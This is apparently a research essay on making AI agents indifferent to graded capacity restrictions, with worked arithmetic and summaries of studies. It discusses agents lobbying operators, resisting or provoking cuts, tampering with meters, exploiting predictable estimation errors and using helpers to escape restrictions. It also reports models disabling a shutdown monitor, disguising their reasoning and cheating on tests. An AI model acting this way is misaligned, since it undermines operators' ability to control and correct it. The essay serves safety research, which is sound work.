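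The study used all personal income tax returns from 2006 to 2009, about 4 million. It estimated how many people would have reported each income without a threshold by fitting a smooth curve to the returns further away from it. Comparing this curve with the actual returns showed how many people had responded to the threshold, from the surplus just below it, and how many had not, from the number who remained just above it, where they were clearly worse off. The main estimates left out anyone who reported a round number of thousands, because people favour round numbers and the thresholds were round numbers too.

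The returns clustered just below the thresholds. At the four thresholds from 300,000 to 600,000 rupees, the surplus of self-employed people was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number the curve predicted for a single 500-rupee step. For wage earners, whose thresholds were smaller and whose contracts often fixed their pay, the surplus was 0.3 to 0.8 times that number.

However, 51% to 86% of the self-employed people in the ranges just above the thresholds, and about 90% of the wage earners there, did not respond at all. Some had apparently misunderstood the tax. Among the self-employed, about 15% to 30% of those just above a threshold had reported a tax bill that didn't match their income, compared with about 5% to 10% of those just below. Responses became stronger over time. Among self-employed people who filed every year, the share just below a threshold rose from 25.2% in 2006 to 32.0% in 2009, and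 the share in the ranges just above fell from 4.3% to 3.6%.

A notch can have a large effect even on people who are barely sensitive to tax rates. In Waseem's model, someone just above a notch would move below it even if they would not change their income at all in response to a kink. This suggests that a boundary in a banded correction could influence an agent that otherwise gains little from changing its capacity.

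Another study in Waseem's thesis bears on misrecorded capacity. Most Pakistani companies paid either 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was higher, so those with profits below 1.43% of turnover paid the turnover tax. Reported profit rates clustered around this threshold in 2006, 2007 and 2009, but not in 2008, when there was no turnover tax. For changes in real production to explain the clustering, a 1% change in what companies kept from additional output would have had to change their output by about 133%. Waseem concludes that companies mainly changed what they reported. They could reduce the profit tax, but not the turnover tax, by overstating their costs.

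These studies don't show how an AI agent would behave. Fixed contracts and misunderstood tax rates kept many people from responding to the boundaries, but neither would stop an agent that calculates its corrected value exactly. An agent that makes no such calculation might not respond to a boundary at all. Operators could still use the studies' method of looking for clusters. They could keep an independent log of an agent's actual capacity and check whether it spends more time than expected just below a boundary. A cluster would show them which boundary to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the agent was seeking the higher payment, since demand on the server could produce the same pattern.

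Artificial agents trained on reward alone can also learn to exploit a payment schedule. In *The AI Economist* (2020), agents trained by trial and error worked and paid taxes in a simulated economy with ten tax periods. Under tax schedules with lower rates on high incomes, the agents learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which reduced the average rate they paid. But this was not a test of notches. *The AI Economist* (2021), a later paper on the same framework, describes schedules that tax the income within each bracket at its own rate, so the total tax has kinks but no jumps.

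### Comparing the remedies

We can compare the possible remedies using one agent. At capacity x, its work is worth 100x, plus 10 if x is at least 0.5, because one of its tools needs that much capacity. A remedy should keep the agent's corrected value unchanged when its capacity falls below 0.5, and the agent should gain nothing if the meter shows 0.49 when its actual capacity is 0.51.

| How the operators compute the correction | Change in corrected value as capacity slips below 0.5 | Gain from reading 0.51 as 0.49 |
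|---|---|---|
| Four equal bands, with a boundary at 0.5 | +25 | 35 |
| A hundred equal bands, with a boundary at 0.5 | +1 | 12 |
| Five equal bands, with 0.5 inside the middle band | −10 | 0 |
| Sum of slopes at the measured capacity | −10 | 2 |
| Difference of level values at the measured capacity | 0 | 12 |

Finer bands are a simple improvement, but each band needs its own value, and the meter's accuracy limits the benefit. If readings can be wrong by 0.02, a misreading is worth about 2 even where the value curve has no jump. Fifty bands already reduce the gap at each boundary to 2, so many more would achieve little unless the operators also improved the meter.

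Computing the correction at the measured capacity removes the boundaries. If the operators subtract level values, this method works even where the curve jumps, but they need a value for every capacity the meter can show. Any error in the meter's reading also changes the correction.

Moving a boundary away from a jump prevents a small misreading near the jump from changing the correction, which is why the agent gains nothing from the misreading with five bands. But the jump now lies inside a band, so the agent loses 10 without compensation when the tool stops working. The operators can't avoid this conflict by choosing a different formula. If they give the agent 10 for losing the tool, and judge that loss only by the recorded capacity, the agent also receives 10 when the record wrongly shows that loss.

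The operators can avoid this by keeping the agent's capacity away from the jump as well. Suppose the meter is never wrong by more than 0.02, and the operators only allow capacities of at most 0.47 or at least 0.53. The reading is then at most 0.49 when the tool doesn't work and at least 0.51 when it does, so an ordinary error can't earn the agent the extra 10. This margin doesn't help if the agent can tamper with the meter and cause larger errors. The operators could also treat the tool as a separate permission, switch it off themselves, and base its part of the correction on whether it is actually available.

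Operators who control capacity exactly can keep a few bands and still have no gap, by holding the agent at the bottom of its band and computing the correction for that capacity. With four bands and a value of 100x at capacity x, an agent with 0.50 available works at 0.50 and receives a correction of 50. If slightly less is available, it works at 0.25 and receives 75. Its corrected value is 100 in both cases, but the operators lose nearly 25 points' worth of work whenever the available capacity is just below a boundary.

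## How accurate must the terms be, and who can compute them?

Even when the record of the agent's capacity is correct, someone still has to estimate what each level is worth, and those estimates will be somewhat wrong. No published work seems to trace the effect of such errors across a series of levels, but the effect follows from the correction formula.

### What an error is worth to the agent

Suppose the estimate of V_c(h) is too high by e(c), where a negative number means that it is too low. The payment for a move from c to c′ is then

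V_c(h) − V_c′(h) + e(c) − e(c′).

The agent also expects V_c′(h) from its work at the new level, for a total of V_c(h) + e(c) − e(c′). Without the move it expects V_c(h), so the move is worth e(c) − e(c′) to the agent. The opposite move is worth e(c′) − e(c).

An error that is the same at every level does no harm. If the estimates for the customer-service agent are 110 and 50 instead of 100 and 40, the correction is still 60. Trouble starts when the errors differ:

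| Level | True value | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 76 | +6 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 38 | −2 |

This agent loses 30 when it is cut from 1 to 0.7 but receives only 24 in compensation, so it would give up as many as 6 queries to avoid the cut. It loses another 30 in a further cut to 0.4 but receives 38, so it would give up as many as 8 queries to bring about that cut. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid levels that the designers overrate and seek levels that they underrate.

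Whether it acts on that reason depends on what influence costs. If an action costs k in reward and makes the move more likely by a probability p, the agent takes it when

p[e(c) − e(c′)] > k.

A message to the operators that makes the cut from 0.7 to 0.4 more likely by 25 percentage points is worth 2 queries to the agent, so it will write the message if that takes less time than 2 queries. There is therefore no fixed standard of accuracy, because the errors only have to be small enough that even the easiest way of exploiting them isn't worth the agent's time. An agent that gets better at persuading people needs more accurate terms even if its work stays the same.

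### Wrong terms in the car factory

Holtman's hand-set rewards for electric cars illustrate this threshold. A reward of 2 per car stopped the lobbying, but 1.5 and 2.5 did not. At 1.5, ten electric cars earn 15 in a step where petrol cars would have earned 20, so each step of delay is worth 5. A step of lobbying gives up one petrol car, worth 2, and delays the press by 0.6 of a step, worth about 3. At 2.5, the same arithmetic favours lobbying for an earlier press. Holtman did not try 1.8 or 2.2, but the gap there would be only 2 per step, too little to make up for the lost car. The agent started lobbying sooner when the errors were larger, and at 0.5 and 3.0 it lobbied from the first step.

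His run with the correction scaled to 0.9 can be read the same way, since underestimating every value by 10% would have the same effect. At the press, the agent expects

V(R_S) + 0.9[V(R_N′) − V(R_S)] = 0.9V(R_N′) + 0.1V(R_S),

so a tenth of what happens after the press now counts in its earlier plans. That explains why the agent no longer built a second petrol line that nobody could stop. Such a line would go on making ten unwanted petrol cars a step, worth −20, and a tenth of that was enough to make the agent choose an equally cheap line that it could stop.

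But a tenth of the loss from the press also counts. With two lines, production is worth 40 a step before the press and 10 after it, so each step of delay saves the agent 3. This made it worthwhile for the agent to lobby in two steps, losing 2 in each, to delay the press by two steps. Holtman doesn't give this arithmetic, but it follows from his settings. It also implies that the same scaling would cause no lobbying in a factory with one line, where a step of delay saves only 1.

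Designers can make up for some inaccuracy by making tampering reduce production. Holtman calls the fraction of normal production that remains during a step spent tampering P_f. Under the exact correction, his agent left the button alone when P_f was 0.99, although tampering would have lost it only 0.2. Under the 0.9 correction, the agent of the one-line factory would lose about 8.65 from a button press, or 5.7 when discounted back to step 3, where Holtman offered it the choice to tamper. P_f would then have to be below about 0.72 to deter tampering. A 10% error in the term therefore raises the production loss needed for deterrence from a negligible amount to more than a quarter of a step's output.

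### Whose estimate counts

Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule is to compute the payment using the agent's own probabilities. The payment and the agent's expectations then come from the same beliefs, so these errors disappear from the agent's point of view. An agent with mistaken beliefs may work badly, but the mistake gives it no reason to interfere with the operators.

The rule is convincing for an agent that uses one fixed set of beliefs for everything, but real systems may keep the estimate in a separate component. In *actor-critic* training, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the reward that will follow. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes to give both the same underlying network, and argues that it is then reasonable to treat the critic's predictions as the actor's beliefs. That seems a fair starting point, but the two outputs learn from different signals and could diverge.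 The paper also warns that a critic trained for accuracy can have an incentive to steer the actor towards actions that are easy to predict. It proposes training two critics in a zero-sum contest, which keeps the incentive for accuracy but gives them no reason to favour one action over another.

Learning raises a different difficulty, because the agent that receives the payment will have other beliefs than the agent that now plans for it. If its beliefs are coherent, this does no damage. An agent that expects to learn by noon whether full capacity is worth 80 or 120, with equal chances, values it at 100 this morning, and the payment it expects for a cut at noon is right on average. Holtman argues that his proof carries over to learning agents if their model of the world is consistent enough at each moment. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a worked case for Sarsa, the learning method whose estimates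 an operator's override can distort. Their correction is

αγ[Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′)],

where a is the action the agent would have taken, a′ is the action it was made to take, and α is the *learning rate*, the weight of each new observation. If the agent rates its own choice at 0.8 and the forced one at 0.2, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the correction is 0.054. That is exactly the amount by which the override would have lowered the updated estimate. Both ratings come from the agent's current table, so the correction works even while the table is wrong.

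A table that starts out empty causes trouble when the correction is a reward. Suppose the customer-service agent has never worked at 0.4 and rates that level at zero. On the day of the first cut, it receives a correction of 100 and resolves another 40 queries, for a total of 140. A trial-and-error learner will raise its rating of whatever it did before the cut, even if it doesn't understand why the total rose. At a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for 0.4 reaches only 26 after ten such days, and it has collected about 260 more than on ten uncut days. The designers should therefore let it learn the value of every level before they give it any corrections.

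The terms are hardest to compute for an agent that has just lost computing time. To set the term for a restoration, it has to estimate what it could do with more computing time than it has, and it can't run the plans that the extra time would allow. Suppose that at full capacity it correctly values full capacity at 100 and 0.4 capacity at 40, but at 0.4 capacity it values full capacity at only 85. If the agent computes each term with the capacity it has just before the change, the term for a cut adds 60 and the term for an immediate restoration subtracts 45. The agent gains 15 from the cycle, so it has a reason to provoke brief cuts.

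A separate evaluator with a constant supply of computing time would subtract 60 for the restoration, which would eliminate the loop. But the restricted agent would then expect 85 − 60 = 25 from being restored, against 40 from staying restricted, and would resist. So the evaluator has to tell the agent its estimate, and the agent has to believe it. The evaluator should share only the number, because a plan worked out at full capacity would give the agent back some of the computing that the operators took away.

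### Bias and noise

An agent can exploit an error in the estimate only if it can predict the error. If the estimate is as likely to be 6 too high as 6 too low, and the agent must act before learning which, it gains nothing on average by influencing the operators. If the estimate is reliably 6 too high, the agent gains 6 each time it causes the move that the error favours.

This affects whether designers should store one set of values or make a new estimate at every step. If a stored table always makes the payment for a cut from 1 to 0.4 too large by 6, the agent gains 6 from the cut and loses it again on restoration, so repeating the cycle earns it nothing more. Suppose instead that a separate evaluator makes a new estimate every hour, and a coin toss decides whether the payment for a cut is 6 too large or 6 too small. An agent that sees the estimate first can get itself cut when the payment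 is too large and restored when the charge is too small. If it loses no utility by influencing the level, it can gain 6 in half of all hours, for an average of 30 over ten hours. The new estimates are unbiased, but the agent can gain more from them than from the biased table because it can choose when the level changes. They are safe only if the agent can't see them before the level changes.

A stored table can't account for everything the agent might do to change the value of a level, so its error depends on the history. An agent that knows the table can take this error into account when it plans.

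Random errors in the estimates can also bias the payment. A level value is the reward from the best available plan, and the plan with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high. Suppose an agent has ten equally good plans at full capacity and four after a cut, and estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5. The highest of the ten estimates is too high by about 7.7 on average, and the highest of the four by about 5.1. The payment for the cut is then about 2.5 too large on average, even though each plan's estimate is unbiased. Holtman similarly warns that agents with imperfect world models have an incentive to find and exploit prediction noise in the weak parts of the model, and recommends marking down any outcome whose prediction is uncertain. If the agent does this, the correction has to use the same discount, or its values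 will again differ from the agent's.

### What more computing is worth to current agents

The query agent's value rises in proportion to its computing time, but measurements of actual agents rarely show this pattern. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agent systems on fourteen open-ended problems, such as packing shapes and speeding up code, with up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per session. It compared results at different budgets using Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A natural baseline is to spend the budget on independent attempts and keep the best one. The best of ten attempts beats a single further attempt ten times out of eleven, so a tenfold budget gains exactly 400 points. Several of the agents did better than this baseline at small budgets, but in the combined results all four had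 fallen below it by the largest budgets.

Elo ratings reflect only which result is better, so designers can use them to compute a correction only if the reward depends on winning. Suppose an agent receives 100 if it beats the result of another full-budget session of its own. At full capacity it wins half the time, so its expected reward is 50. If a tenfold cut lowers its rating by 400 points, its chance of winning falls to 9% and the correction is about 41. If the cut lowers its rating by only 200 points, its chance is 24% and the correction is 26. Designers who assumed the 400-point loss from the reference line when the true curve had flattened to a 200-point loss would set the correction 15 too high.

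The accuracy of V_c also depends on how the agent uses its token budget. With Kimi K2.7 on one packing problem, Liu and colleagues found that three parallel sessions beat a single session of the same total length by 264 points, equivalent to winning 82% of the time. At small budgets a single session was better. V_c assumes that the agent acts as well as it can, so a calculation for 100 million tokens would assume something like three sessions. If the agent runs only one, the calculation overestimates its value at high budgets but is about right at low ones, which gives the agent a reason to seek a budget cut.

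Other experiments from 2026 used scores that convert more directly into a correction:

- *MolmoWeb* (2026) gave two small web-browsing agents up to four parallel attempts at each task and had a language model pick the best one.
- *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked the scores that agents reached as they used up their tokens on improving another model at maths (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).
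- *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) varied the number of tokens a web agent could spend on thinking.
- *InfoOrgBench* (2026) compared two levels of reasoning effort for GPT-5.6 Terra on tasks that involve organising scattered information.

If each percentage point or point of score is worth 1 to the agent, the terms come out as follows.

| Experiment | Cut | Correction |
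|---|---|---|
| *MolmoWeb* | Four attempts to one | More than 20 |
| *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, programming | Second half of the tokens | 9.8 |
| *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, maths | Second half of the tokens | 2.1 |
| *A Subgoal-driven Framework* | 8,192 thinking tokens to 256 | 8.2 |
| *A Subgoal-driven Framework* | 16,384 thinking tokens to 8,192 | −6.5 |
| *InfoOrgBench* | High reasoning effort to the lower setting | −1.0 |

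A formula that assumed steady progress would be badly wrong for the programming task. The agents gained 51.8 points in the first half of their budget and 9.8 in the second, but the formula would set the compensation for losing the second half at 30.8 points, about three times too much. On some tasks, though, a cut greatly reduces performance. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find a particular sequence in a long text, reports that every model lost a great deal of accuracy with little or no reasoning.

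The negative terms need care because an agent that acts as well as it can would never lose from a larger allowance. It could leave the excess unused. The web agent, however, succeeded on about 26% of tasks with 16,384 thinking tokens and 32.5% with 8,192, so by these figures it gained from the cut. Each budget in the experiment was a fixed setting, and a version that chose its own amount of thinking reached 32.12%. The correction for this cut would be zero or more if based on the ideal agent, but −6.5 if based on the agent as measured. If the agent really does perform worse with the larger budget and knows it, only the measured figure makes it indifferent. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.0 to +0.7, so even the sign of the term is uncertain.

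Narrowing such intervals takes many runs. To estimate the difference between two success rates near 30% with a standard error of 2 points, designers would need about 1,050 runs at each level. The result would also be an average over tasks, whereas the correction needs the value at the agent's actual history. Suppose a cut lowers the agent's expected utility by 20 on difficult tasks and by nothing on easy ones, and the designers always compensate with the average of 10. An agent that can tell the tasks apart will resist cuts during difficult tasks and provoke them during easy ones. Liu and colleagues found that the budget at which an agent fell below the reference line on one problem differed from the figure for the whole benchmark. They leave open whether anyone can predict this budget without measuring the entire curve, which would require the agent to do the task several times first.

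### Language models

Holtman's agent can compute its corrections because it has an explicit value function. A language model outputs probabilities for the next piece of text, and these don't include an estimate of expected reward at a given level of restriction. Designers can prompt the model for an estimate, but the answer is more text, which may not match whatever drives its actions.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) offers a possible substitute. It estimates a language model's utilities over a set of outcomes, including some in which the model's preference between two things is later reversed. Larger models disfavored such reversals more strongly. Designers could apply the same method to outcomes such as "finish this task with 40% of the computing time" and use the differences in utility as level values. But these utilities would reflect preferences among short descriptions, on a scale with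 no fixed relation to task reward, and someone would have to show that they predict what the model does halfway through a task.

The simplest place to put a correction is the prompt. *Corrigibility Transformation* tested its own design this way on three models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When the prompt mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time. When the prompt instead gave them the transformed goal, which credits a model as if it had refused the shutdown and adds a small bonus for accepting it, the rate fell to 1.0%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated in about 92% of cases, so they had not given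 up on the task.

That result is encouraging for a correction stated in words, such as a promise to credit an agent with the queries it would have resolved at full capacity. Nobody would have to calculate that number in advance. But the experiment concerned shutdown, and it shows only that models follow a goal described to them, not that they have the goal themselves. The paper suggests that training would instil the goal more robustly, but leaves testing this to future work.

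In training, the term could enter through the reward. No published work seems to have tried this with restriction levels, but the actor-critic method suggests a procedure:

1. Give the critic the current level as an input, and train it only on runs in which the level never changes, so that it learns V_c.
2. In other runs, change the level partway through.
3. At that point, ask the critic for the value of the old level and of the new one, given the same history, and add the difference to the model's reward.
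4. Keep these runs out of the critic's training data, so that no corrections find their way into the level values.

Trainers without a critic could copy the agent at the moment of the change, let several copies finish the task at each level, and add the difference between the average rewards to the agent's reward. With eight copies per level and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of that difference would be 25 percentage points. This noise would slow learning, but the model couldn't learn to exploit it because it can't predict it. A critic's estimates vary less but carry more risk of bias, and training will reinforce any behaviour that gains reward from a consistent bias, whether or not the model plans to exploit it.

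A trained model might remain some way from indifference even if the terms are exact. When the reward is perfectly balanced, resisting a cut brings the same reward as accepting it, minus whatever the model loses by resisting. Only that loss would train away a habit of protecting resources that the model already had, perhaps from human writing. If the loss is tiny, training will hardly weaken the habit. Trainers could add a small penalty for resisting, but only for the kinds of resistance they can detect.

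## Does an indifferent agent prepare for a lower level?

With exact correction terms, an agent at level c plans as if it will stay there permanently. It therefore has no reason to prepare for a lower level, even if it knows the precise time when the operators will impose one.

### Investing for a future that never comes

Holtman demonstrated this by letting the agent in his car factory stop production for one step to build a line that makes 20 petrol cars per step instead of 10. The agent does this even in step 6, although it foresees the press at the end of that step, and so gives up ten petrol cars for a line it never uses.

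The compensatory reward at the press includes V(R_N′), which is calculated as if petrol production continues, and in that case the new line would double the agent's reward. In a run of 25 steps, the agent gives up a reward of 20 in step 6 and receives a compensatory reward that is larger by about 173.

The agent is much less willing to invest in electric cars, which are all it should build after the press. In another set of runs, it could stop production in step 3 to build a line that makes 20 electric cars per step. Under Holtman's settings, the line would make up for the lost production within four steps of the press. But before the press, 20 electric cars are worth the same as 10 petrol cars, so the line adds nothing if petrol production continues, and the agent doesn't build it. It invests only if the line makes 25 or more electric cars per step, which are worth more than the petrol cars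 even before the press.

In his later paper on repeated updates, Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness". He compares the agent to a well-run government agency that keeps granting subsidies for solar panels until the day the policy changes, even though its staff may know the grants are failing. He lists the lost foresight among the drawbacks of corrigibility, though he doesn't consider it a flaw in the government agency.

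The agent also fails to protect abilities it already has. Holtman added a process that disables electric car production at step 10 unless the agent stops it in step 3, which means building one fewer car. An uncorrected agent stops the process, but the corrected agent builds the extra car instead. After the press, it builds electric cars for three steps and then nothing for the rest of the run. The compensating term subtracts V(R_S), so it makes up for any reward the agent can no longer get after the press.

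### Helpers that keep running

Soares and colleagues prove that their agent gives up nothing to keep its shutdown behaviour working, and the proof also covers the helpers it builds. In their example, an agent writes the software that controls heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines halt on a shutdown command would take a little extra work, so the agent doesn't do it. They see a conflict between two of their five requirements, because an agent that pursues its normal goal exactly until the shutdown button is pressed can't also give up part of that goal to make sure that its helpers will stop.

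Holtman tested this with a second petrol line run by a sub-agent. The main agent can build a line that obeys a stop signal or one that never stops, and both take the same resources. An uncorrected agent builds the line it can stop, because each unwanted petrol car would count against it after the button press. The corrected agent is indifferent between the two. Even when the corrected agent has a line it can stop, it sends the signal only after the press. The signal takes one step to arrive, so the line makes ten more unwanted cars. The uncorrected agent avoids this by sending the signal one step earlier.

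Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility requires more than this. A corrigible agent should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least tell its programmers about them. (Thorstad leaves repair and preservation out of his version of the shutdown problem.) Carey and Everitt note that utility indifference gives an agent no reason to maintain equipment it needs only for shutdown, or to make sure it receives the correct instruction. They prove that the method can produce an obedient agent, but the proof assumes that the agent will still be able to obey, no matter what it has done beforehand.

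In another example, the agent obeys and the outcome is still bad. Half the time, an operator wants the agent to shut down, and she tells it to unless it has manipulated her. The agent's reward favours manipulating her. It then follows every instruction it receives, but she sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown she would have wanted. Her expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had simply shut down.

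Operators who use a dial depend even more on good information. To choose between 0.4 and 0.7, they need to know what the agent is working on, which jobs would continue at a lower level and how much each level would slow the agent down. Often only the agent has this information, and it has no reason to share it if doing so takes time away from its task.

### What the neglect costs under partial cuts

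No published work seems to apply these results to capacity levels, but the query agent can serve as an example. It is running at full capacity with ten hours left, and it knows that the operators will cut its capacity to 0.4 after five hours. It could spend half an hour training a small model that would raise its rate at 0.4 from four queries an hour to seven. The small model is no use at full capacity, and the agent can't train it at 0.4 because training needs too much memory.

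| | No small model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Queries before the cut | 50 | 45 |
| Correction at the cut | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 − 35 = 15 |
| Queries after the cut | 20 | 35 |
| Total queries | 70 | 80 |
| Agent's total reward | 100 | 95 |

The operators would get ten more queries if the agent trained the model. But the correction falls by exactly the 15 queries that the model adds, so the agent would only lose half an hour's work.

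An agent that is still running after a cut can make up for some of this neglect. Once it is at 0.4, it plans as if it will stay there, so it looks for methods that suit its new level. The lasting harm comes from having skipped preparations that needed the capacity it has just lost. For example, if the cut clears the memory that holds four hours of intermediate results, the agent can no longer save them. It would have saved them beforehand only if something else, such as a crash, might have destroyed them while it was still at its old level. If the agent loses access to a customer's account, it can no longer look up the details that a colleague would need to take over the case.

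This matters more when the operators make cuts often. Training the small model takes 5 queries' worth of time and saves 15 if the cut comes, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a cut is above one in three. If people press a shutdown button once a year, an agent that never prepares for it loses little on most days. But a busy server might reduce the agent's share every afternoon. If the agent could keep using the small model, training it once would gain 295 queries over twenty such days.

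### A threshold for every level

Holtman's repair fills the empty slot in R_N′ with a penalty term, g_c. At each step before the press, the agent loses 10,000 if a press at that moment would leave it able to earn less than a threshold under R_S. The threshold is 5 in all his simulations. The same term applies in the imagined future behind V(R_N′), so its effect doesn't depend on when the press comes and it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

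With g_c, the agent gives up one car to protect electric production. It also builds the version of the second line that it can stop. A line that never stops would lose 20 per step after the press, while the main line could earn only 10, so the value under R_S would fall below the threshold. Holtman covers this by adding a sixth requirement to the original five, that the agent should have an incentive to maintain whatever it needs for minimally successful shutdown behaviour.

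The following extension to restriction levels is new. It gives each level k a threshold τ_k and, at every step, subtracts a penalty from the reward for each level whose value V_k(h) is below its threshold. The check has to use values based on the task reward alone, because otherwise the penalties would change the values being checked. The level values in the correction terms, however, must include the penalties. The proof of indifference then still works, since the penalty is part of the reward at every level.

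Whether this makes the query agent prepare depends on the threshold for level 0.4. The threshold has to shrink as the remaining time runs out, so it is easiest to set it per remaining hour:

- At 3 queries an hour, the agent already meets the threshold with its old method, so it doesn't train the small model.
- At 6, it avoids the penalty only by training the model, so it does.
- At 8, even the model isn't good enough. The agent pays the penalty either way, so it has no reason to train the model.

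The operators therefore have to estimate roughly what the agent could achieve at each level if it prepared well, which is harder than estimating what it can achieve now. Holtman could use a very low threshold because he wanted to protect only a minimum. Without the disabling process, his agent could earn about 86.5 after the press, so most of that could disappear before g_c had any effect. With ten separate permissions, operators would need up to 1,024 thresholds or a rule that generates them.

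The operators should also settle the thresholds before they switch the agent on. A lower threshold can spare the agent a penalty, so the agent has a reason to influence any later revision. The operators could instead treat each revision as a change of reward function and correct for it.

### What a large penalty makes the agent do

At 10,000 per hour, an action that lowers the risk of a one-hour shortfall by one in a thousand is worth 10 to the query agent, as much as an hour of work at full capacity. The agent could therefore spend most of its time on backups. Soares and colleagues warned against requiring an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" for this reason, because the agent would use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

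The penalty can also lead the agent to resist its operators. Suppose they want to delete the small model to free disk space. If nobody records this as a change of level, no correction covers it, and the agent has an incentive of 10,000 an hour to stop them.

A penalty proportional to the shortfall would be safer. Suppose the operators check the agent once, when it has five hours left, and expect it to be able to resolve 30 queries at 0.4 from then on. Without the small model it can resolve only 20, so a penalty of 1 for each missing query would total 10. That is enough to make the agent spend 5 queries' worth of time on training, but far too little to justify hours of precautions against unlikely events. The penalty has to apply whether or not the cut comes, because otherwise the agent would again have a reason to influence the cut.

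Neither kind of penalty ensures that helpers respect a restriction. Holtman points out that g_c overlooks a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines, because R_S counts only finished cars. Partial restrictions make this problem worse. In his factory example, petrol cars count against the agent after the button is pressed, whereas a resolved query is still worth 1 after a cut. If the query agent starts a helper on another account that stays at full capacity, V_0.4 goes up, and the agent meets its threshold more easily. The rule is meant to make the agent prepare for a restriction, but it would reward the agent for escaping it. To prevent this, the operators have to calculate V_0.4 as if the cut applied to every helper, and they can do that only for helpers they know about.

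Another of Holtman's suggestions seems more practical here. If components with a built-in stop function are always the cheapest, an agent will use them without any special incentive. Operators could similarly make it easiest to start helpers through a service that gives each one its parent's current level. Holtman also expects advanced agents to prefer sub-agents they can stop and redirect, because the agents will often be unsure which sub-goals they will pursue later. This preference gives an agent control over its helpers, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to cut their capacity when the operators cut its own.

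### Why the agent doesn't ask for more

When operators add capacity, the correction is negative and cancels whatever the agent expects to gain. Suppose a job takes the agent eight hours by hand or one hour with access to a database, and asking for access takes a minute. Because of the correction, the agent would gain nothing from access, so it does the job by hand rather than spend a minute asking.

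This is an advantage when extra capacity is risky and the operators can see when the agent needs it. They don't have to wonder whether it is exaggerating. Carey and Everitt's definition of safe shutdown behaviour doesn't rule out such manipulation. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. A correction for added capacity removes the agent's reason to do that.

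Indifference is a disadvantage when only the agent knows which permissions are missing. Operators who grant just the permissions a task seems to need will sometimes guess wrong, and an indifferent agent has no reason to tell them. It might work on a software repair for hours without mentioning that it lacks permission to submit the result.

Weakening the correction would not solve this. Suppose the operators deduct only 54 instead of 60 when they raise the query agent from 0.4 to full capacity, so that it gains 6 and has a reason to ask for the increase. To keep it from profiting from repeated cuts and restorations, they must also add only 54 when they cut its capacity back to 0.4, so each cut leaves it 6 worse off. Whenever the corrections cancel over a cycle like this, the agent has as much reason to resist losing a tool as it has to ask for it.

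The operators could instead give the agent a separate reward for accurately listing the tools it lacks and the time each would save. The reward would be the same whether or not they grant any of the tools. To check the estimates, they would have to grant some tools on a trial basis. They should choose these at random, so that the agent can't use its report to influence which tools it gets.

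## Do other designs handle graded restrictions better?

Utility indifference keeps the agent's original goal and adds compensating rewards. Other designs change which outcomes the agent compares, how far ahead it looks, or what it gives up to hold a permission. Most of them concern a shutdown button or ordinary software permissions, so some new results must be derived to apply them to graded restrictions.

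One test case shows how the designs differ. The query agent has ten hours left and resolves ten queries an hour at full capacity or five at half. The operators cut it to half capacity at the start and restore it after five hours, so it resolves 75 queries instead of 100. Under utility indifference, the agent receives compensation worth 50 queries when they cut its capacity and gives back 25 when they restore it, so its total is still 100.

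### Preferences only within the same level history

Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such an agent prefers a ten-step trajectory with more reward to one with less, but it has no preference between a ten-step trajectory and a five-step one, so it gains nothing by delaying shutdown.

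Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this kind. The agents moved around a small grid collecting coins, and could step on a button that made the game longer. Cullen and colleagues measured two things:

- *Neutrality* is −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), where Pr(l) is the probability that the game has length l. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent brings about each half the time and 0 if it always brings about the same one.
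- *Usefulness* compares the coins an agent collects with the most that any agent could expect to collect in a game of that length.

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

A partial restriction doesn't change the length of a trajectory, though. The query agent works for ten hours with or without the cut, so it prefers the trajectory with 100 queries and would give up as many as 25 queries to get it. To cover partial restrictions, the definition would have to replace "same length" with "same history of restriction levels", meaning the same level at every step. No published work seems to make this change, but the definition is easy to extend. A shutdown is then the case in which the level drops to 0 and stays there.

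With the new definition, the agent compares different ways of spending ten uncut hours with each other and, separately, different ways of spending five hours at half capacity and five at full. It has no preference between an uncut history and a cut one, so it has no reason to give anything up to block the cut or the restoration. Designers also don't have to estimate how valuable each capacity level is, because the agent never weighs one level against another.

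The change may even solve the problem of preparation. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, Thornley's agents decide as though they can't affect how long they will go on acting. An agent that treats levels this way gives each possible history of levels a fixed weight and chooses the plan with the best weighted result. In the earlier example, training a small model reduces the agent's output from 100 queries to 95 if its capacity isn't cut, but raises it from 70 to 80 if its capacity falls to 0.4 after five hours. With equal weights, the average is 87.5 with the model and 85 without it, so the agent trains the model, which an indifferent agent would not do.

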